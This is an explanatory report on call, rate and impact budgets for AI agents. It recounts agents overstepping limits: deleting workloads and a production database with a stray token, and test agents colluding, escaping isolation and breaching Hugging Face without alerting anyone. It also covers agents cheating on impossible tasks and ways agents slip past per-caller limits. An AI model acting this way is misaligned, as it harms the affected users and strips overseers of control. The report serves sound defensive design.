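An operator might prefer to let the agent estimate its own budget, or ask for more when it runs short. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They recorded five strong models working on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse that the models had to manage. They then replayed each run to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the budget it would still need or declare the task impossible. The budgets were mostly in tokens of text, so the results apply to calls only indirectly.

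The models' estimates were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates of the budget still needed outnumbered overestimates. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Skill at the task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at estimating, so choosing a stronger model doesn't guarantee better budgeting. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% versus 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true figure less often (23.1% of the time versus 36.5%).

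An agent's estimate is a poor basis for its limit, and its request for an extension may come too late. Its judgment that a task is impossible is more useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first such judgment would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for tasks that are cheap to run and easy to restart. For expensive ones, the system could alert a person instead of stopping.

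Training can improve how agents use a budget, as Lamb and colleagues found with small models, but the results depend on how overspending is penalized. One of their rewards gave −1 to any run that went over budget, even if it solved the task. This generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method at each budget. A milder reward, which gave zero to runs over budget, averaged 3.3 points below. The harsher reward scores failing within budget above succeeding over budget, which may have made the agent too cautious near the limit. No method produced perfect compliance, so the external cut-off is still needed.

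### What counts as one call

What a budget counts also changes what agents do. A step limit counts blocks of code rather than calls, so Lamb and colleagues told agents with a step budget to group independent calls into one block. Agents trained to respect the budget made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, but only 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per step, despite having the same instructions.

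Packing was modest in these tests, probably because many calls need the result of an earlier one. Refunds don't depend on each other in this way, so one short program could send all 120 refunds from the recall example in a single step.

Packing also removes the chance to catch a mistake partway through. An agent that sends refunds one at a time can see after the first that the amounts are wrong, but one that sends all 120 in a single program sees this only after the last. A tight step budget therefore works against the general instructions in the same experiment, which were to write small pieces of code and to check that everything worked before making an irreversible change.

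Counting every call fixes this problem but can create another. Lamb and colleagues told agents with a call budget that batching would save nothing and that looking up a tool's documentation counted like any other call. They also advised the agents not to make calls "just in case". This advice is sensible for saving calls, but it also discourages an agent from checking a supplier's bank details before a payment. Separate budgets for reads and writes avoid this, because a check then doesn't use up the allowance for payments.

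Zhao and colleagues count every call in a batch separately, which is also the safer rule for a gateway. But when a tool accepts a list, one request to delete 500 records still counts as a single call under any of these rules, unless the gateway reads the request and counts each record against the budget.

### Choosing the number

The best basis for a limit is a record of how many calls similar tasks have taken. Lamb and colleagues chose their training budgets this way. They measured how much an agent used when its reward ignored the budget, then took points along that distribution. For their larger model, half of the runs used at most 22 calls and 90% used at most 29. Three other studies show how far above the average a limit has to be before few tasks reach it:

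| Study | Average calls per task | Limit | Tasks or runs that exceed or exhaust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, payments | 191 | 287 | 10% |
| Dragic and colleagues, factory questions | 15 | 30 | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues, web search | 16 | 50 per tool | 0.8% |

These limits are between 1.5 and about 3 times the average, so no single multiple works for every job. A limit near the average is too low. The median DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run in BizAgentBench took 182 calls, so a limit of 182 would have stopped about half of the runs.

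The higher limit, 287 calls, would have stopped about 15 of the 150 runs. If those runs succeeded as often as the rest, the operator would lose roughly six or seven of the 65 successes. The loss would be smaller if most long runs come from stuck agents, and larger if most come from agents with long tasks.

One of the reference solutions takes 282 calls. A limit of 287 would leave an agent on that task only five spare calls, while an agent on the shortest task could use more than five times what it needs. Operators should therefore set limits by type of task where they can. They also need data from many runs to estimate the long tail, because in a sample of 150 only one or two runs lie above the 99th percentile, which makes an estimate of that point very unreliable.

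The operator has to weigh the lost work against the damage that extra calls could do, including extra attempts by the agent at something it shouldn't do. For the refund agent described earlier, the rate limit allows 170 calls in the 15 minutes before a person intervenes, so raising the count limit from 182 to 287 makes no difference in that time. If nobody intervenes and there is no impact budget, it raises the worst-case loss from $36,400 to $57,400. The $5,000 impact budget reduces both figures to $5,000. An operator who can measure and cap impact can therefore set a generous count limit and lose very little finished work. Without an impact budget, the count limit has to prevent the damage by itself, and a tight limit on writes is better than a tight limit on all calls.

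How much work is lost also depends on what happens at the limit. If the gateway pauses the task and asks a person for more calls, a legitimate task is delayed instead of lost. At 100 tasks a day, that person would review ten requests a day if 10% of tasks reach the limit, or one if 1% do. A warning at 80% of the limit, like the one Dragic and colleagues used, could also prompt an agent to finish the payments it has begun before starting new ones.

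Before raising a call limit, the operator should check which limit stopped the work. Xu and colleagues included tasks that needed 30 calls, and all 80 attempts at them failed. A higher call limit would have changed almost nothing, because no agent got past 23 calls and 69 of the attempts had exceeded a separate budget of 128,000 tokens.

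## Two deletion accidents: a fast loop and a single destructive call

When a gateway can't estimate the value of what an agent is about to destroy, only the limits on call count and call rate are left to contain the damage. These limits work well against a mistake repeated many times but do almost nothing against a single very large one. An agent at Anthropic deleted about 200 programs in 90 seconds. An agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's main database with a single call.

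### An empty filter

Sachin Malhotra works on the systems that test and merge code at Anthropic. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an agent that set out to delete workloads (programs running on shared machines) it considered no longer useful. One selection step returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting around 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs, and Malhotra says some may have had no checkpoint, a saved copy of progress from which a job can restart. The amount of work lost is unknown.

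A missing filter can do this because an object must meet every condition in a filter to qualify, so when there are no conditions, everything qualifies. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of machines, follows this rule. According to its *LabelSelector* reference page, an empty selector matches all objects, while a null selector matches none. Malhotra doesn't say whether this exact rule caused the accident.

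Software without AI has failed in the same way. Perot and Schulman (2018) describe one case in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*. A Google engineer tried to erase the disks of one rack of machines, but a faulty query sent every machine in Google's content delivery network to be erased. The clean-up took two days of manual work. They argue that it is easier to safeguard the automation than to fix everything that uses it. This argument is even stronger for agents, because their calls are harder to predict.

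The agent at Anthropic was using Malhotra's own access token, so it could delete anything that he could. Removing its permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have to do every legitimate deletion. A cap limits the damage while letting the agent keep the permission.

### What a cap on deletions would have saved

The agent deleted about 2.2 workloads a second. If a gateway had allowed 30 deletions an hour, using a token bucket that holds 30 permits, the agent would have run out of permits after about 14 seconds, and about 170 workloads would have survived.

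An agent that kept retrying would still have deleted the remaining workloads, because the bucket gains a new permit every two minutes. All 200 would be gone after 5 hours and 40 minutes. That is long enough for someone to notice during a working day, but perhaps not overnight. A gateway could also suspend the agent after a few refusals until a person has looked at it.

Under the same limit, a legitimate clean-up of 200 finished workloads would also take 5 hours and 40 minutes. After the accident, a team working alongside Malhotra's built a cap with an exception for such cases. A program checks each deletion before the cluster carries it out, and allows a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each namespace (a named section of the cluster). People can bypass the cap when they need to, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run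 the command.

This is a reasonable way to handle bursts if the person sees what the command will delete. With the cap off, an engineer who runs an agent's command without noticing the empty filter would delete everything. Showing the number of matching workloads first would make that mistake much easier to catch.

Prisma, which makes database software, has a similar rule. Since version 6.15, its software has refused the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. An agent it fails to detect can presumably still run them.

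Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of deletions. This is true of a limit on each caller, but a limit on each namespace could have missed the accident completely. If the 20 engineers had a namespace each, with ten workloads in it, the agent would never have reached a limit of 30 in any of them. A limit on each caller has the opposite weakness:

| Accident | Deleted with a limit of 30 per caller | Deleted with a limit of 30 per namespace |
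|---|---|---|
| One agent deletes 10 workloads in each of 20 namespaces | 30 | 200 |
| Twenty agents each delete 10 workloads in the same namespace | 200 | 30 |

An operator who runs many agents needs both limits. Malhotra also recommends allowing more deletions in the caller's own namespace than in a shared one.

### One call at PocketOS

The PocketOS accident happened on April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

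To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed volume deletions. The agent then sent a single volumeDelete request, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

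The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed another company's production database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

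Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that volumeDelete took effect immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

The two accounts differ on tokens. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that nobody could restrict one to a single environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some restricted to one project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the accident. But Crane has a point about the tokens' powers, because apart from a system for outside apps, the types Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but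 not which operations it can perform there.

The agent also had a written rule against destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested. Git manages versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as real understanding, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

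### Stopping a single large action

A rate limit would not have stopped this call, because it was the first, though Crane lists the lack of one among Railway's faults. Any agent that may delete volumes needs an allowance of at least one deletion. With only one call, the worst-case loss is the smaller of the per-call cap and the impact budget, and PocketOS had neither.

A per-call cap needs a suitable unit. A cap on the number of objects would stop a single delete request whose empty filter matches 200 workloads, but it would not stop the deletion of one volume, which counts as one object however much data it holds. A gateway could instead block the deletion of any volume that is above a certain size or in use by a running service. These rules are crude, since a small database can be worth more than a large archive, but the gateway can apply them without an estimate of the data's value.

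Recoverable deletion avoids the problem of valuing the data in advance. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post, explains how the 48-hour delay works:

1. The system marks the volume with the time at which it will delete it.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits until someone cancels or the 48 hours run out.
4. If someone cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data permanently.

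In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, this delay was optional. The code deleted the volume immediately if a request didn't specify the delay or lacked certain details about the user or the change. The safer default is to delay every deletion unless a person with special permission requests an immediate one.

People can make the same mistake as the agent. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same call. The customer asked for the data back in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour delay. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups.

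Delaying deletion also has limits. A volume deleted on Friday afternoon is gone for good on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone has read the email. The agent must not be able to skip the wait or empty the store of deleted items. Even if the data is restored, the service may have been down in the meantime.

Recoverable deletion, where available, is probably the best protection against bursts of deletions. An agent could delete 200 unused volumes in a minute and a half, and an engineer could restore any deleted by mistake, so that operation would not need a strict rate limit. Running programs are harder to protect this way, because stopping a training job destroys any progress since its last checkpoint.

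If an action can't be made recoverable, a second person has to approve it. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't be enough, since an agent that can send a volume's identifier can usually send its name too. Approval by message works only if the agent can't read the messages. Approval requests also need to be rare enough that people read each one properly.

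### Which actions an agent can take alone

Malhotra has two ways of deciding which actions need another person. One is to consider whether a mistake would be noticeable. Suppose engineers have told the test system to skip an unreliable test. If an agent wrongly switches that test back on, builds fail visibly and someone can skip it again. If an agent wrongly skips a working test, a bug can reach customers even though every check passes. Anthropic's agent may therefore switch tests on, but only the engineer on call may skip them.

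The other is the undo test, which checks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and whether the possible damage is acceptable if the agent gets the action wrong. If both are true, the system records the action and lets it go ahead. Otherwise another person has to approve it.

| Action | Does a mistake show? | Way back | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a skipped test back on | Yes, builds fail | An engineer skips it again | Agent |
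| Skip a test | Often not | An engineer switches it back on, after noticing | Engineer on call |
| Turn on a feature for internal users | Yes, they report bugs | The agent turns it off | Agent |
| Delete another engineer's running job | Yes | None | Agent up to the cap, then a person |

An operator needs to consider both how easily people can notice an agent's mistake and how easily they can undo it. Everyone at PocketOS could see that the database was gone, but that didn't help them recover it. A skipped test is easy to reverse, but only after someone notices it.

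The examples don't follow the undo test strictly. An agent that re-enables a software test can't undo that action, because it has no permission to skip tests, so the undo test would require approval. Malhotra allows the action without approval because an engineer can easily fix it. In practice, an action seems to be allowed if anyone, not just the agent, can reverse it quickly.

The undo test is an easier way to judge impact than putting a price on a lost training run, but its yes-or-no answers can't be added into a running total. Many small, reversible actions can still be expensive together, so Malhotra puts a rate limit on every write, including reversible ones.

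Whether an action passes the undo test also depends on the interface the agent uses. Before Railway changed its system, deleting a volume passed the first half of the test in the dashboard but failed it through the API. An operator can check this beforehand by deleting something unimportant through the interface the agent will use, then trying to restore it the same way.

### Alarms on totals

Some problems appear only when many actions are counted together. Another of Anthropic's agents investigates failed test jobs and opens a discussion thread for each one. Malhotra's team counted these threads, and one morning an alarm paged the engineer on duty because the hourly count was far above normal. Each thread was reasonable by itself, since a job had failed, but dozens of the jobs showed the same error, caused by one infrastructure fault.

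The team added an instruction to look for a shared cause before opening separate threads, and the agent followed it when the problem came back. Malhotra says a written instruction like this works about 80% of the time. That is enough to reduce duplicate threads but would be a poor safeguard against accidental deletions.

An alarm can't replace a cap when the agent is fast. If an alarm had gone off at the 30th deletion, an engineer would have had 76 seconds to understand it and stop the agent before the last workload disappeared. With a cap of 30 deletions an hour, the engineer would have had more than five hours. Similarly, a delay on deletion gives administrators time to act on Railway's email.

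Alarms also let a team allow low-impact actions without predicting exactly how many an agent will need. The team can set a generous limit, observe normal use and investigate when the number of actions jumps. But someone has to receive the alarm and be able to stop the agent.

### Who the gateway thinks is calling

A limit on each caller works only if the caller can't choose its own name. Malhotra gives the example of an agent that uses up the allowance for "Sachin" and continues as "Sachin two" with a new one. With 30 deletions per name, an agent could delete all 200 workloads under seven names with hardly any delay.

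At Anthropic, each agent session runs beside a proxy, a gateway that all its outgoing calls pass through. The proxy holds the real credentials and adds the agent's identity to every call. When the agent starts a job on the cluster, Kubernetes labels the job with this identity, and any jobs that job starts inherit the label. A gateway can then count deletions by all these jobs against the same budget.

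The proxy can also add a session number so engineers can tell which session is causing trouble. The budget shouldn't depend on that number alone, because an agent that can open sessions could then get a new budget by opening another one.

None of this helps if the agent has another way to reach the service. The PocketOS agent sent its request with curl, a general program for making web requests, using a token it had found in a file. A gateway that checked only calls to the agent's official tools could easily have missed it. Sending all network traffic through the proxy prevents this, as long as the proxy also removes any credentials the agent supplies. If the proxy forwards them, an agent that finds a forgotten token can still do anything the token allows.

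## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: limits on attempts across many agents

An organisation can limit each of its agents and still face a large total risk, because even a small chance that any one agent acts out of scope adds up over thousands of agents. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own budget, and some budgets were large enough for several days of work.

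### Scale and timing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the test in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. An unreleased research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these agents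 made mistakes, so the counts are approximate.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents that are using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic takes the service down. OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it. |
| July 7 | The cyber tests resume. |
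| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it stops the tests. |

Three hours after the first message on the new message board's main channel, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 11, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

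OpenAI took 12 days to stop the tests after the agents first reached the internet. This is the reaction time T in the worst-case formula, which was only 15 minutes in the refund example. Over 12 days, a limit of ten calls a minute would let a single agent make 172,800 calls.

### Why individual budgets didn't end the work

OpenAI gave the agents different budgets for reasoning, the text that a model generates while it works on a problem. METR's public report leaves out the exact budgets but says that many agents ran for several days.

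When one agent's budget ran low, another could take over. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, and the project continued after the first agent's limit ended its run.

A nearly empty budget also made some agents easier to recruit for risky work. Agents that coordinated others looked for those with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks.

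Many of the agents had tasks they probably could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. METR cites a higher estimate from the test's creators, who say 30–40% of the targets are impossible to attack in the required way. Both figures could be right, since a correct answer doesn't prove that an agent used the required method.

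Agents were also more likely to join the message board at higher reasoning settings. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that almost none joined at the three lowest of the seven settings and about 7% joined at the highest.

### A formula for repeated attempts

In Bouke's model, an agent's run ends when the agent completes its task, stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a person), or acts outside its scope. If an attempt leads to none of these, the agent tries again until it has used up its attempts.

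The model uses these quantities:

- **s** is the chance that the agent completes the task on a given attempt, if it is still running.
- **g** is the chance that it stops safely on that attempt.
- **e** is the chance that it acts out of scope on that attempt.
- **h** is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason, so h = s + g + e.
- **K** is the largest number of attempts allowed.
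- **F(K)** is the chance that the agent acts out of scope within K attempts.

To act out of scope on the fourth attempt, for example, an agent must first get through three attempts without finishing, stopping or acting out of scope. The chance of that is (1 − h)^3, so the chance of an out-of-scope action on exactly the fourth attempt is e(1 − h)^3. Adding up these chances for all K attempts gives:

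F(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

An operator can also start from the highest risk it will accept, ε, and work out the number of attempts. If ε is at least e/h, any number will do. Otherwise the limit is:

largest K = ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose s = 0.10, g = 0.05 and e = 0.01, so h = 0.16. These rates are illustrative because no published report gives measured rates for the July agents. For a tolerance of 3%, the formula gives 3.75, so the operator can allow three attempts. The risk is 2.5% after three attempts and 3.1% after four.

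If the task is impossible, s falls to 0 and the agent keeps trying for longer. The table shows how much the risk then depends on safe stopping:

| Task | Chance of stopping safely per attempt | Risk with 3 attempts | Risk with 50 attempts | Risk with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.05 | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Impossible | 0.10 | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible | 0.05 | 3% | 16% | 17% |
| Impossible | 0 | 3% | 39% | 100% |

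The risk is about the same in every row with three attempts, but ranges from 6% to 39% with 50. An operator who can't tell which tasks are impossible therefore needs either a tight limit on attempts or agents that are good at stopping.

### What a limit on attempts costs

A limit of three attempts would also prevent much of the useful work. In the example, an agent whose task is possible completes it 62% of the time with 50 attempts but only 25% with three. When the rates are constant, a limit reduces completed tasks and out-of-scope actions by the same proportion. Because s is ten times e, there are ten completions for every out-of-scope action at any limit.

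A looser limit works better when some tasks are impossible, because impossible tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going. Suppose 22 of every 100 tasks are impossible, matching the share that no model had solved. After 20 attempts, about nine runs are still going, and six of them are on impossible tasks. Stopping there loses about 3% of the completed tasks and prevents 29% of the out-of-scope actions on impossible tasks.

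This supports setting the limit well above the normal number of attempts, as the office-task results also suggested. Even with that limit, an agent in this example would still act out of scope on about 12% of impossible tasks.

### Fifty agents with three attempts each

If N agents run independently, the chance that at least one acts out of scope is 1 − (1 − F(K))^N. With 50 agents and three attempts each, the 2.5% risk per agent becomes a 72% risk for the group.

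A single agent with 150 attempts at one possible task has a risk of only 6%, because it nearly always finishes or stops long before the 150th. Fifty agents start 50 runs, each with its own chance of going wrong. One agent that did 50 tasks in a row, with three attempts at each, would also have a 72% risk. An operator therefore has to consider the total number of runs as well as the limit on each one.

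Tightening the limit can't solve this, because the risk for 50 agents is 39% even with one attempt each. To bring the risk down to 3% with three attempts each, e would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,200.

Better instructions and controls might achieve that for a small group. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the software and system prompt from its public products could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In the example, a hundredfold reduction in e would lower the risk to about 1.3% for 50 agents, but the risk for 10,000 agents would still be 92%.

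### Where the assumptions fail

**The chance of an out-of-scope action may rise during a run.** OpenAI found that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working. Suppose an agent with an impossible task has a 5% chance of stopping safely on each attempt. Its chance of acting out of scope is 0.2% on each of the first ten attempts and 2% on each later one. An operator who measured only the first ten would predict a 3.6% risk over 50 attempts, but the true risk is 17%. A limit of ten attempts would keep the risk to 1.6%, so the limit reduces risk much more when the chance rises later in the run.

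The chart of reasoning settings doesn't show how much the rate itself rises. Longer runs give an agent more chances even at a constant rate, and the hardest tasks tend to run longest.

**Agents may not be independent.** The July agents shared discoveries, and most ran on the same model. Without independence, the formula gives only a range. For 50 agents with a 2.5% risk each, the chance that at least one acts out of scope could be as low as 2.5%, if they all act out of scope together, or as high as 100%. The average number that act out of scope is about 1.3 in either case, but a shared cause can concentrate the damage in one event.

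Communication can also change the rates. When one July agent found working credentials, it posted them for the others, which made it easier for them to get in. Fifty communicating agents could perhaps be treated as one agent with 50 times the attempts, but Bouke regards this as a hypothesis to test. In the example, it would give a risk of 6%, compared with 72% for separate runs.

**Agents may behave differently when they know their budget.** Suppose an agent with a possible task takes more risks on its last attempt, so that e rises from 0.01 to 0.05 for that attempt. With three attempts, the total risk rises from 2.5% to 5.4%. Reducing the limit to one attempt only lowers the risk to 5%, because that attempt is also the last. This is a realistic concern because some of the July agents took risks as their budgets ran out, although their situation was unusual.

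The web-search tests showed that telling agents their budget can help them finish more work, so it seems better to tell them the limit than to hide it, and to give them an acceptable way to stop when they reach it. Operators should also measure the risk at the limit they plan to use, because a result from a 50-attempt test may not apply to a 10-attempt deployment.

### Making it possible to stop

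An agent needs a real option to stop safely. Bouke cites results from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag a task for a person instead. This is strong evidence for offering such an option, though it doesn't show whether the agent stopped earlier or became less inclined to cheat in general.

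Many agents continue when they should stop. In another test that Bouke cites, nine models worked on 1,036 tasks from which researchers had removed a necessary tool. Depending on the model, agents continued in 24% to 74% of cases. Extra calls can also undo a correct decision to stop. In a test with a limit of eight searches, further searching overturned 20% to 67% of initially correct refusals.

The July agents could have stopped and reported the problem, but METR found no case in which one alerted a person. Its search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to report. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

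A stop command also has to work. In an earlier Anthropic test, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. An operator who looked only at the outcome would have recorded that the agent kept going.

A monitor can end a run when the agent doesn't. In the example of an impossible task with 50 attempts, a monitor with a 10% chance of ending the run on each attempt would reduce the risk from 16% to 6%. A monitor that only keeps a record would leave the risk unchanged.

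The gateway also affects e, the chance that an agent tries something out of scope multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In one evaluation that Bouke reviewed, agents tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in three. Counting only the successes would hide how often the agents tried. The same problem affects the 840 runs in which agents built on GPT-5.6 obeyed a ban on one tool because, as Bouke points out, the software blocked that tool, so no violation could have succeeded.

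### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

Bouke examined 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that nobody had published enough data to estimate these rates.

| Question about the 102 evaluations | Number |
|---|---|
| Do they record out-of-scope actions or broken task rules? | 87 |
| Do they record safe stopping as an outcome of its own? | 26 |
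| Do they do both? | 20 |
| Do they merge running out of budget with failure? | 79 |
| Do they leave unclear whether the agent knew its budget? | 90 |

Recording an exhausted budget as a failure hides whether the agent gave up or ran out of attempts. Suppose 30 of 100 runs are recorded as failures under a limit of 20 attempts. If all 30 agents reported that the task was impossible, a higher limit would add no risk from those runs, but if all 30 were still trying, it would give each of them more chances to act out of scope. The failure count is 30 in both cases, so an operator can't use it to choose a limit.

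The evaluations also counted attempts in 17 different units, including tool calls, turns and minutes, so three attempts could mean three calls in one study and three long sessions in another.

The incident reports have similar gaps. In 13 of the 22 incidents, the agent continued instead of stopping, and five reports don't include this information. In six incidents, the agent couldn't complete the task within its scope, and in nine others it is unclear whether it could. Twenty incidents had effects outside the permitted scope, but this isn't a success rate for out-of-scope attempts, because people are more likely to report an incident that had an effect.

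These counts involve some judgement. When a second reader checked the incidents, the two readers agreed on safe stopping in 77% of cases but on whether the task was possible in only 55%. For the evaluations, treating partial and unclear answers as merged would raise the count from 79 to 90. Bouke designed both the model and the audit questions, so the audit favours the data the model needs. The main finding is still convincing, because even on the most generous reading, no evaluation has all the necessary data.

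### What limits could have done in July

METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's plans concentrate on isolation, monitoring and faster shutdown. The following conclusions about call limits are therefore inferences.

A limit on each agent's calls to Hugging Face would probably have done little. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. That is an average of about 24 for each of 700 agents over a weekend. The real distribution was surely uneven, and one event may not equal one call. But even several times that number would fit within a limit of 400 calls per agent and, spread over two days, would be far below a limit of ten calls a minute.

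A limit shared by all the agents could have been much stricter. The test didn't require contact with Hugging Face's internal systems, so the whole group should have been allowed none. But as in the PocketOS accident, the agents found routes that a gateway on their official tools would have missed, including one through a computer outside OpenAI.

Counting messages across all agents could have raised an alarm early. After three hours, the 53 agents on the new message board had posted about 22 messages each, which might not look suspicious for any one agent. Together they had posted nearly 1,200, on a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. The total volume of agent traffic had already exposed a problem once, when it took the service down on July 4.

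Shorter runs would probably have slowed the attack. It began about three days after the message board was started, and agents with large budgets coordinated much of the work in between. But messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped, and OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. A new agent could read the messages and continue the work with a fresh budget.

Stopping the whole group at once would have been more effective. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped together, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack hadn't produced the information the agents were looking for. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped but thinks something outside them, rather than their budgets, ended their runs.

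OpenAI is now building tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Stopping the agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On July 19, agents in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. A new call budget for each agent would not have prevented this, because the earlier agents had already done most of the work needed to gain that access.

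## A simulated purchasing fleet: a budget for irreversible loss

An organisation that wants to limit what its agents do together needs one running total for the whole fleet, in a unit that applies equally to a supplier order, a refund and a signed contract. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler use the money the organisation could not recover if an action turned out to be a mistake. They tested this in a simulation of the fleet of fifty purchasing agents mentioned earlier, where the organisation can tolerate a loss of $250,000 per trading day.

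The name "irreversibility budget" appeared slightly earlier in *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposed one for military drones. Each call scores between 0 (a database query) and 1 (sending an authorisation to release a weapon), and a drone has to stop and ask its commander once its scores add up to the limit. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have 5.0 each but share a collective limit of 25.0, so they can't all use their full allowance. These scores are easy to add up, but a total of 5.0 could mean fifty minor actions or five of the most serious. A total in dollars is clearer, and people can later check it against the organisation's actual losses.

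### What a purchase costs the budget

If an agent orders $30,000 of parts by mistake, the buyer rarely loses the full amount, because it may be able to cancel the order, return the parts or resell them. The remaining loss varies by purchase, so the budget needs a rule for turning a range of possible losses into one charge.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge a high quantile of the loss, such as the amount it does not exceed in 95% of cases. In their simulation, the buyer loses 25% of the price on average and no more than 52% in 95% of cases. The charge is therefore 52% of the price, or $15,600 for a $30,000 purchase.

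Sixteen such purchases use $249,600 of a $250,000 budget. The gateway refuses the seventeenth, because only $400 is left. With a cap of $50,000 on each purchase and no shared budget, all fifty agents could make one:

| | 16 purchases, within the budget | 50 purchases, each within its own cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | $480,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Total charge | $249,600 | $780,000 |
| Average total loss | $120,000 | $375,000 |

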